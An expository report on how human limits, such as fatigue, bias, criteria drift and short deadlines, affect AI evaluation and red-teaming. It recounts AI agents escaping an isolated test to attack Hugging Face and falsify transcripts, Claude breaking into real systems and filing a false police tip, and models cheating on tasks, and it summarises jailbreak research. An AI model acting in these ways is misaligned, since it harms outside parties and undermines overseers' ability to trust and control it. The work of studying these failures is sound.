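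As a session went on, judges' scores rose by about 1.1 points an hour and became more alike, while each rating took less time. Thomas and colleagues interpret this as falling effort, because a tired judge may find it easier to assume that a page is adequate than to check. The first rating of a session also influenced later ones, an effect called anchoring, which faded after about ten ratings. Judges who began with "bad" were 9% more likely than usual to use "bad" again and 14% less likely to use "perfect".

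These effects were small next to the differences between people. The middle half of the judges spanned 13 points, even after allowing for time in the session. The study measured shifts in ratings, not missed faults, so it can't show that a tired judge overlooks dangerous answers more often. Its results are still a good reason to have people rate competing models at the same time of day and in mixed order, particularly when the models are expected to differ only slightly.

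### Missing the second fault

An inspector who has found one fault is more likely to miss another in the same item. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search. Berbaum and colleagues (1990) showed readers chest X-rays that contained an abnormality, with and without an artificial lung nodule added. The readers were worse at detecting the original abnormality when the nodule had been added.

Later studies of timing and eye movements found that radiologists often keep searching after they find one abnormality and still miss the second, although the name "satisfaction of search" suggests that people stop looking once they are satisfied. The first find may take up attention or memory, or lead them to look for more of the same. Fleck, Samei and Mitroff (2010) produced similar errors in people searching for simple shapes, and found that the errors depended on time pressure and on how common the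 easy targets were.

A reader who catches an agent cheating on a test may therefore overlook a less obvious but more serious fault later in the same transcript. Pass-or-fail marking, which the international institutes used in their joint exercise, makes this more likely because a second fault doesn't change the mark of a transcript that has already failed.

### Reading thousands of transcripts

Faults in transcripts can be far rarer than the targets in any of these experiments. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. A person with a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion would find about five of the six but also raise about 22,000 false alarms. That criterion would be the best one only if a miss were about 23,500 times as bad as a false alarm.

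Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies the share of faulty AI transcripts and measures how many faults people miss. Human readers' usual sensitivity is also unknown, and probably differs greatly between faults. For example, a stolen password is easier to recognise than deliberate underperformance, which can look just like an honest failure.

The effect of rarity is likely to apply to reading transcripts too, because it appears in several kinds of search and in expert work, and the reasoning behind the criterion doesn't depend on vision. The effect could be stronger or weaker in transcripts. Readers can go back over a passage or search for a word, which should help. But a transcript can be very long, the fault may occupy only a few lines, and the reader may not know what it looks like. The evidence on vigilance applies less well, because most transcript readers can take a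 break without missing anything.

The volume of material may be the more immediate limit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three people spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. To read them all, each person would have needed to finish about 72 a day. The investigators instead left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable".

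### The attack on Hugging Face

Those transcripts came from a cybersecurity test that OpenAI ran in July 2026 on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. OpenAI had tried to isolate the test from the internet, but the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to METR, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

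METR's remit did not include OpenAI's own investigation process, so the account of what staff noticed comes mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed what, and how | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on using the board |
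| 27 June | A security monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Monitoring systems raised an alert after a shared software service failed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI took the service offline and made fixes; cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
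| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI investigated and stopped the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised them | OpenAI informed Hugging Face, and told the public on 21 July |

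The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI took about a week after the attack to connect it with its own test. The alert that led to the discovery was about separate activity against OpenAI's systems. None of the checks described in OpenAI's account detected the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

Poor attention doesn't explain the earlier delay well. On 27 June the tool worked, and people investigated, correctly traced the activity to the test, and judged that it could continue. In the chain from the first section, they saw the behaviour but did not recognise how serious it was. Rarity may have contributed, since responders who deal with many harmless alerts have reason to want strong evidence before stopping a test. This is a guess, because OpenAI's account doesn't say how many harmless alerts they were handling.

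OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, although one team had seen it in May and responders had traced it in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the May sighting and the June alert among the signs that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

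The lack of anyone assigned to read the messages is a better explanation than missing logs. METR's datasets lacked a small fraction of the activity, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, but the investigators could still read tens of thousands of messages. The alerts in OpenAI's account came from tools that monitored its networks and services. The test ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public products, and the company says its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. It now plans to monitor agents' written reasoning as well.

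A lack of weekend staff may have mattered too, but it doesn't fully explain what happened, because people at OpenAI investigated all three alerts that came at a weekend, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. 11 and 12 July were also a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the platform has since changed its own alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

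### Incidents already in the logs

Anthropic had records of its cybersecurity evaluations for months before anyone searched them for real-world incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted a review of 141,006 runs. The review began on 23 July and by the next day had identified three incidents involving three organisations, the earliest from April. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the outside company that built the tests had noticed. Two of the organisations had not noticed the incidents either, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published the paper.

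A search that succeeds within a day is strong evidence that the logs were adequate and that nobody had looked for the right thing earlier. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that real-time monitoring would have helped. The quick search probably makes the incidents seem easier to find in April than they were, because by July OpenAI had shown everyone what to search for.

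The first search was also incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts and missed a set that also had internet access. In August, staff collecting material for METR came across that set and found a fourth incident, from January. Reviewers could not have found it by reading the first set more carefully. Anthropic then ran an automated search of about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the only incidents of that severity were the four Anthropic already knew about.

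A less serious case took longer to come out than the July attack. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes Claude getting around restrictions and submitting sensitive forms on real websites, some run by government agencies. The company says the cases it has found had minimal effects. In one, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip, claiming it might have seen someone near the scene.

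Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) dates the discovery to 28 September, when Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs. If that is right, the tip went unnoticed for 72 days, and the police learned of it nine days after Anthropic did. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police found the submission after Anthropic told them about it, and that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded. The spam filter kept a false lead away from detectives, but it also removed the best chance that someone outside Anthropic would notice the problem.

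So missing logs can't explain this delay. Someone may have read the transcript and passed it, or nobody may have read it until September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it had told Claude not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A reviewer who checked only for broken rules could therefore have passed the run. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

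Anthropic has also built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human, as its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes. This means people don't have to search hundreds of thousands of harmless runs for a handful of bad ones. People still have to decide what each alert means, and OpenAI's response went wrong at that step on 27 June.

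## How do instructions and expectations steer the search?

Most evaluators start from someone else's instructions, and wording alone can change what people decide. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the descriptions counted lives saved, 72% chose the programme with a certain outcome, but only 22% did when descriptions of the same programmes counted deaths. Psychologists call this the framing effect. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in red-teaming.

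They first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human red-teamers and 190 automated, and found thirteen ways the instructions differ. Four concern the text itself: how specific it is about the risk, how long it is, whether it gives examples, and whether it defines harm. The other nine are the testers' expertise, the system they attack and how they reach it, what they may and may not do, their role, how success is judged, the format of their reports, limits on time or queries, whether they work at the same time, and their incentives.

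Instructions range from a single line to more than 500 words. Ganguli and colleagues asked their crowdworkers to make the AI "behave badly", while other organisers named a risk and listed its subcategories. Instructions for people often limit what they may do, but those for AI agents often tell the agent to ignore ethical constraints. Two teams could test the same model for the same kind of harm with instructions that have almost nothing in common. Many reports leave the instructions out, so readers often can't compare them.

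### A simulation with 22,500 attacks

To see whether such differences matter, Feffer and colleagues took five sets of instructions written for human red-teamers. These came from Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets in total. The least detailed versions named only the kind of harm, the next named a narrower category within it, and the most detailed added one specific harm from that category.

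The same model, GLM-4.7-Flash, then wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them with a standard automatic method. The attacks targeted five open-weight models. There were 22,500 attacks in total, and 20,812 gave usable results. A model judge rated each answer from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
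| Detail about the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

All four features had statistically significant effects, but together they explained only about 6% of the variation in outcomes. The small recovery at the highest level of detail came entirely from psychological harm, where the success rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. For the other two kinds of harm, success rates fell with each increase in detail. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe physical harm triggers a well-guarded model's safeguards. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks for physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with the least detailed instructions and about 5% with more detailed ones.

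Examples had the largest effect in the table, but that effect is also one of the least certain. The researchers deliberately varied only the kind of harm and the level of detail. Examples and definitions came with the original texts, so comparing instructions with and without them means comparing a few organisations' texts, which also differ in tone, layout and rules. Even the effect of detail is hard to isolate, because each kind of harm had only one narrower category and one specific harm, and these may have been easier or harder to elicit than others.

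Feffer and colleagues also conclude that the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of model, but the five models they targeted were fairly similar in how well they resisted attack. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target multiplied them by about 1.31. Either change would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% or 21%. When the researchers added a proprietary frontier model that was much harder to attack, the targets varied so much more that a typical change of target would multiply the odds by about 5.7. When comparing a weak model with a strong one, the model therefore matters far more than the instructions.

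### How well did the results hold up?

The paper's abstract reports that the same patterns appeared with the frontier model as attacker and as target, but the detailed results are more mixed. Against the frontier model alone, definitions had a clear effect. The effects of detail and examples were barely significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.047 and 0.049), and length had no significant effect.

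When the frontier model rewrote the instructions and made the attacks, detail and length had clear effects, but examples and definitions did not. Examples and definitions became significant when the researchers stopped controlling for other differences between the five original texts. Without that control, their apparent effects could reflect anything else shared by the texts that included them. The replication therefore supports the effect of detail best.

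Every tester in these simulations was a language model, so the study doesn't show how instructions affect people. Language models react even to changes in formatting, and Feffer and colleagues accept that some effect was almost inevitable. Some of the first-draft attacks in the appendix are harmless, such as a request to explain climate change or design a logo for a coffee shop. A person would be less likely to misunderstand the job that badly, so people might be less sensitive to wording. They might also be more sensitive in some ways, for example if a long list of rules made them cautious. An experiment that gave different instructions to randomly chosen groups of human red-teamers could measure this.

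The success rate is also based on the number of attacks, so it doesn't measure how many different faults they found. Examples could raise the rate by giving testers something to copy, but also make them less likely to find anything new. A team trying to show that a known weakness exists might therefore include examples, while a team looking for unknown weaknesses might do better without them.

Feffer and colleagues recommend that red-teamers publish their instructions, or at least describe them along the thirteen dimensions. If a report mentions no psychological harms, readers need to know whether anyone asked the testers to look for them. The case for this recommendation doesn't depend much on the simulation.

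### Tests that people expect to pass

Evaluators also bring their own expectations. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to give it more weight. According to *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a review of earlier research, software testers tend to write more tests that confirm a program's expected behaviour than tests that could make it fail. For example, if a specification says that a form accepts ages from 18 to 65, entering 30 tests the expected behaviour, while leaving the box empty or pasting in a paragraph of text tests input that the specification may not mention.

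In a controlled experiment, Salman, Turhan and Vegas (2019) gave each of 42 graduate students a specification and asked them to design tests for the program. The students designed significantly more tests that followed the specification than tests that went beyond it. Time pressure did not significantly change this. By contrast, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of AI-assisted pathology, cites research in which criminal investigators relied more on their existing beliefs when they were short of time.

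The experiment shows a clear preference, but it's harder to say how much of it was a mistake, because some tests have to check that a program does what its specification says, and nobody knows the ideal mix of tests. The participants were also students, and experienced testers may have learned to look for failures.

An older puzzle shows when the preference for testing cases one expects to fit does harm. Wason (1960) told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed that the numbers had to rise by two, proposed sets such as 8, 10, 12, and were told each time that the set fitted. The rule was actually any three numbers in increasing order, and only 6 of the 29 participants got it right at their first attempt. Klayman and Ha (1987) later pointed out that testing cases one expects to fit is often sensible, because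 it will often expose a wrong guess. It fails when the guess is narrower than the actual rule, as it was here.

Red-teamers are trying to break the model, so they are less likely than software testers to check only that it works. They can still make the mistake Wason described, which is to test only cases that fit their own hypothesis. Someone who believes that role-play gets round a model's safety rules may try fifty role-play prompts, succeed with many, and never discover that a plain request would have worked too. The developer might then fix the response to role-play and leave the wider fault in place.

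Expectations can also affect which results people check. METR, for example, found its seven faulty tasks by looking at failed runs, but a task that is too easy by mistake is more likely to show up among passed runs. METR also looked for cheating, which covers part of this problem. In general, an evaluator who investigates only disappointing results will tend to push scores upwards, even if every correction is right.

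### What the fingerprint examiners knew

Forensic scientists have studied a related problem called contextual bias, in which information from outside the evidence changes how an expert reads it. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) tested five experienced fingerprint examiners. Each unknowingly re-examined a pair of prints that they had judged to be a match about five years earlier. A colleague told them that the pair came from a notorious case in which the FBI had wrongly linked an American lawyer to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. This implied that the prints did not match. Three examiners now said the prints didn't match, one said there was too little information to decide, and one still called them a match.

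Five people is a very small sample. The study also had no comparison group who saw their old prints again without the story, so some of the changes could have been ordinary inconsistency.

A second study, by Dror and Charlton (2006), dealt with that objection. Six examiners each re-examined eight pairs from their own past cases, half of them with a suggestive detail such as a suspect's confession. They changed 4 of 24 decisions with such a detail and 2 of 24 without one. The difference was in the expected direction, but if the details had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about a third of the time. The study may be stronger evidence that experts sometimes contradict themselves even without new information.

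Larger studies gave mixed results. Hall and Player (2008) gave 70 fingerprint experts the same poor-quality print with a report of either a murder or a forgery, and found no significant difference in their conclusions. The reports varied the seriousness of the crime but didn't suggest an answer. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) suggested answers to 43 experts, who were more cautious than a comparison group and gave fewer definite conclusions and fewer wrong ones. Novices were more likely to follow a wrong suggestion. Context seems to affect experts, but these studies don't show a consistent size or direction for the effect.

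An evaluator reading an unclear transcript is like a fingerprint examiner with a smudged print. An odd shortcut may look like cheating if the evaluator has heard that the model often cheats, but like a harmless mistake if the model has a good reputation. Dror's results are a reason to worry about this effect in AI testing, but they don't measure how large it is there.

There is also a good argument for using such information, since a reader should require less evidence of cheating from a model that cheats often, as the arithmetic of rare faults shows. But people can count the same information twice. Suppose a reader marks an ambiguous run as cheating partly because of the model's record, and a manager then treats the mark as fresh evidence that the record is accurate. The manager will be too confident, even though each person reasoned sensibly. Blinding the reader to the model's identity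 would keep the evidence from the run separate from the model's record.

### Who decides what counts as harm?

Some of the most important expectations are built into a test before anyone runs it. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or use collections of red-teaming prompts. Ten reused existing collections and often adopted their definitions of harm. One interviewee took a definition of toxicity from the software that classified the model's answers. Another chose a collection because earlier papers had used it, which made a fair comparison possible. This is a good reason for an individual researcher, but if everyone follows it, the field may keep testing for the same harms.

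Interviewees also made their own choices about what to test. One concentrated on illegal activities because they seemed more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another team, studying stigmas, asked people for examples and read the literature, then kept only the stigmas that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the US. A third interviewee removed 100 copyright prompts from a well-known benchmark because he disagreed with how its makers had labelled them. Each choice may be defensible, but a reader who sees only the final success rate wouldn't know about it.

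Nineteen of the 22 looked only at single prompts, so they would have missed harms that develop over a conversation. None had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science, although one pointed out that judging instructions for making a poison takes professional knowledge.

The interviewees disagreed about when to define harm. One defined 22 categories of harm before testing began. Another collected real users' attempts to trick a chatbot and sorted them into six types of risk afterwards. Defining categories first keeps a test close to its original purpose but can miss harms that nobody expected. Sorting afterwards can catch them, but the result depends more on who does the sorting.

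Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews provide little evidence of how AI companies make these decisions. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, give organisations advice but no data on whether it works. They argue that red-teaming has become too focused on flaws in models and neglects the people and other software around them. Before anyone designs a system, they want a broad group to agree on what it must never do.

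Agreeing early on what counts as harmful makes it harder to redefine an embarrassing result as harmless later. But people have trouble listing every harmful action in advance, as Anthropic found when Claude sent a false police tip through a form that its instructions hadn't ruled out.

### When graders change their standards

People often don't know what they consider a bad answer until they see one. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They watched nine professionals who build products with language models use a tool for designing automatic checks. The participants had 100 outputs from a model that picked out the names of people, organisations and other things in tweets. They marked outputs as good or bad and chose criteria for the tool to apply.

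Five of the nine wanted to add new criteria when they saw kinds of bad output they hadn't foreseen. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them, for example, began by failing any output that included a word that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they decided it was enough if most of the words were proper nouns. One of these two also twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades.

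Criteria drift can be a form of learning. The graders may have realized from the outputs that their first rule was too strict for the product they had in mind. On this view, a team that refuses to change its criteria is ignoring evidence. One participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

Changing the criteria during grading can also be a form of bias. Shankar and colleagues describe participants as changing their criteria to fit the model's behaviour better, and criteria that move towards whatever the model does will make it look good. Suppose two models each include a stray word in 30% of their outputs and make no other errors. A grader who marks the first model strictly, then relaxes the rule to allow stray words before marking the second, will pass 70% of the first model's outputs and 100% of the second's, although the models are equally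 good. Even if the relaxed rule is better, the comparison is wrong until the grader re-marks the first model under that rule.

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues later studied how people's criteria change when they see outputs, in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024). They recruited five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had received help from a dietitian or tutor. Each participant read three prompts in the relevant field, such as a request for a weight-loss plan, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three models' answers to each prompt and revised or added to their criteria. Five language models did the same task.

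The results support both readings. One dietitian had already ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, and also ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. Dietitians wrote an average of 1.2 criteria about the safety of diets before seeing any answers, and added or revised 2.0 afterwards. The language models added or revised an average of only 0.2 after seeing the answers. Szymanski and colleagues found that people often wrote new criteria in response to errors and omissions, while the models mostly described what was already in the answers.

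But the answers people read also influenced their criteria. Before reading them, none of the dietitians or teachers wrote a criterion about visual layout. Afterwards, the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 each and the teachers 1.8, and some of these were for features that the answers already had, such as bulleted lists. The criteria written by experts, lay people and models also became more alike. If the answers had used a different layout, the experts might well have asked for that instead.

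The study had no group that wrote criteria a second time without seeing any answers, so some of the additions may have come from having longer to think. It also didn't test whether the revised criteria caught more faults. A follow-up could have people apply the old and new criteria to a fresh set of answers with known errors. New criteria that caught more of the errors would show that the graders had learned something, whereas criteria that mainly passed more answers, including the bad ones, would show that the graders had got used to the model.

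## What do deadlines and small budgets leave unfound?

Clear criteria only help with behaviour that the model shows during the test, and evaluators can afford a limited number of runs. Suppose a model does something harmful in one run out of every 1,000, on average. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once is

P(at least one case) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the rate of the behaviour and n is the number of runs. With 300 runs this gives 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26%. Roughly three teams in four would run the test and see nothing wrong.

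Finding no cases of a behaviour still rules out high rates. A behaviour with a true rate of 1% would fail to appear in 300 runs only about 5% of the time, so a team that sees no cases in 300 runs can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/n, where n is the number of runs. In a widely used model, a behaviour can cause a lot of harm even at rates far below the limit.

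| True rate | Chance of seeing it in 300 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance | Cases in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 | 10 |

These figures hold only if evaluators recognise the behaviour every time it occurs. If they recognise it 80% of the time, they need about 3,700 runs instead of 3,000 for a 95% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs in one run in 1,000.

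The chance of finding a rare behaviour also depends on how many different situations a team tests. Suppose the behaviour always appears in one situation out of 1,000 and never in the rest. With 300 runs, a team that tries 300 different situations has a 26% chance of finding it, but a team that tries ten situations 30 times each has only about a 1% chance. Repeating tasks gives a steadier score, so a team with a fixed budget has to choose between measuring known behaviour precisely and looking for rare faults.

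Checking whether a fix has worked takes even more runs. A team would need over 23,000 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that a fix has halved a rate from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. With 300 runs of each, it would expect to see fewer than one case in total.

Scarce data can also make capability estimates almost useless. When METR excluded the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, it estimated a time horizon of 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks.

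Evaluators can use statistical forecasting to estimate how a model will behave over more queries than their budget allows them to run. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimated, for each test query, the probability that the model would respond with a particular harmful behaviour. They then projected how the highest of these probabilities would grow as the number of queries rose. Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The method works only for behaviours that somebody has already thought of, and only if the test queries resemble real use.

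### How much effort is enough?

A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have given it too few attempts, too little computing power or a poor scaffold. Its best observed performance is therefore only a lower limit on what it can do. Evaluators who stop early will tend to understate its capability, which is dangerous if a developer uses the result to argue that the model is safe.

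The American and British AI safety institutes tested an early version of OpenAI's o1 during a limited period before its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Staff tried the tests on a sample of tasks, checked the results for problems, adjusted the prompts and environments, and ran the full set. They then worked on the problems that remained and ran the full set again. They also had to adapt their scaffolds because this version of the model made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes warned that their results might understate what o1 could do, and that longer testing with more resources could lead to clearer conclusions.

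Allowing more attempts made a modest difference. On 40 cybersecurity challenges, o1 succeeded in 35% of single attempts and solved 45% of the challenges at least once in ten tries. If every attempt had had a 35% chance of success, ten tries would have solved about 99% of the challenges. So o1 probably solved some challenges fairly reliably and others hardly ever. Extra attempts help most with tasks between these extremes. The extra attempts also widened o1's lead over the best comparison model from 5 percentage points to 10.

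More recent models can use much larger budgets. For *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had seven models attack simulated networks, including a company network that took 32 steps to compromise fully. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. An attacker would need money to do this, but no special skill. METR, however, saw modest gains beyond 5 million tokens when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on its own tasks. A budget that is enough for one set of tasks can be far too small for another, and evaluators can only find out whether theirs is enough by trying a larger one.

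Tests of safeguards depend on effort in the same way. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent models many randomly altered versions of each harmful request. They succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on 41% of requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. A team that stopped at 100 would have missed nearly half of the requests that succeeded within 10,000.

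What testers find also depends on how many hours experts can spend looking. The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests, in two models released six months apart. They needed about 10 minutes for the older model and more than seven hours for the newer one. The newer model's safeguards were clearly better, but experts who had only an afternoon would have reported finding no universal jailbreak.

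### How long do evaluators get?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a news summary of that report, eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups had recently been given just days to evaluate models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* repeats the newspaper's comparison of six months of testing for GPT-4 with days for o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

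OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The comparison with GPT-4 may also exaggerate the change, because OpenAI probably had to invent many tests for that model that it could reuse for later ones. But efficiency alone is a weak answer to the two-month delay in finding those capabilities, unless the automated tests would have found them sooner.

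METR's own caveats fit the newspaper's account. In 2024, it could not put a confident upper limit on the abilities of o1-preview and o1-mini in the time it had. In April 2025, it said its evaluation of o3 was relatively short and used only simple scaffolds, and that it expected more elicitation to produce higher scores.

In September 2026, METR had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5, about as long as it had spent on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the year before (METR, 2026). It used five tasks and worked through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. The evaluation, which METR called preliminary, looked at whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research and did not try to assess the model's alignment.

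When access is short, evaluators must rely on existing tests. The tasks that failed to give an upper limit for Claude Mythos 5 in June were a minimal set chosen for speed, and METR concluded that it would need to develop more hard tasks ready to use. Evaluators can develop such tasks before they receive a model, but someone has to fund that work between evaluations.

METR had far more time at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 28 person-weeks. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staff surveys, data on computing and staffing, and test results for unreleased models. Even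 so, the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR had both kinds of access. Its observations from 23 September relied on an API and some information from Anthropic. For a broader understanding, METR refers readers to the later assessment, which drew on much more internal information. As part of the longer project, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Evaluators with only an API would have struggled to judge this.

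The longer project doesn't show what extra time would achieve on its own, because METR also had better access and was asking a different question. More weeks with an API would help evaluators run more tasks and improve their elicitation, but would not answer every question about alignment. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether models are simply getting better at evading a developer's monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to internal systems.

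### Do people miss more when they are rushed?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives AI evaluators different deadlines and counts the faults they find. Studies of time pressure in other kinds of inspection have had mixed results.

Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, analysed about 12,000 food-safety inspections in the United States. Inspectors reported about 4% fewer violations for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day, possibly because they were tired. They also reported about 5% fewer when an inspection was likely to keep them past their usual finishing time, which is more like a deadline. The effects are small, but they come from professionals doing their normal work. The true number of violations is unknown, so the study measures how strict the inspectors were, not how many violations they missed.

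A controlled experiment in software testing found no such loss. In *Time Pressure*, Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues (2014) had 54 students design test cases and review software requirements with and without time pressure. Under pressure, the students got more done per hour and their results were not significantly worse, though the study was fairly small and could have missed a modest loss of quality. The researchers suggest that moderate pressure for short periods can be useful in well-structured, straightforward tasks. Salman and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, also found no significant effect of time pressure on students' preference for tests that followed the specification.

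If total hours are limited, dividing them between several people may work better. In *More Testers* (2013), Mäntylä and Itkonen compared students who had two hours to test a program with students who could take as long as they liked. Five of the time-limited testers, using 10 hours in total, found 71% more defects than one tester without a limit, who used 9.9 hours. This fits the evidence that different evaluators find different faults. The larger group also produced more duplicate and invalid reports, which someone had to sort out.

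Auditors work to time budgets, which set how many hours they should spend on each part of an audit. In an experiment with professional auditors, McDaniel (1990) found that tighter time budgets made them more efficient but less effective. In a survey by Kelley and Margheim (1990), more than half of the junior auditors admitted to taking shortcuts in the past year that reduced the quality of an audit. Such surveys can't show how many errors resulted, and people may under-report their own lapses.

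In Braun (2000), auditors had to record the number and size of the errors in a set of accounts, some of which also contained signs of possible fraud. Those under greater time pressure recorded the errors about as well as the others but paid less attention to the signs of fraud. They seem to have prioritised the task they had been told to do over the less explicit one.

AI evaluation includes both kinds of work. Running an established benchmark is a well-structured task that evaluators may be able to do quickly without losing much. Noticing something strange in a transcript is more like noticing signs of fraud. A tight deadline might therefore barely change the main score but make evaluators less likely to spot an unexpected fault. Braun's study makes this plausible, but testing it would require an experiment with people who read transcripts.

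### Can developers make up for a short final test?

One answer to complaints about short tests is that developers test a model throughout training, so the last few days are only a final check. Testing throughout training gives people time to build tests, fix bugs and learn how to elicit the model's best work. It also lets developers find problems early enough to correct them easily.

Results from testing an earlier version of a model, called a checkpoint, apply to the released model only if the two behave alike. The Decoder reports that OpenAI told the Financial Times the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models, while a former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the final models. Both could be right, because a small change may barely affect an average score but still alter a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs. Detecting that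 difference would take thousands of runs of each version. US AISI and UK AISI warned that an updated version of o1 might produce different findings from the one they had tested.

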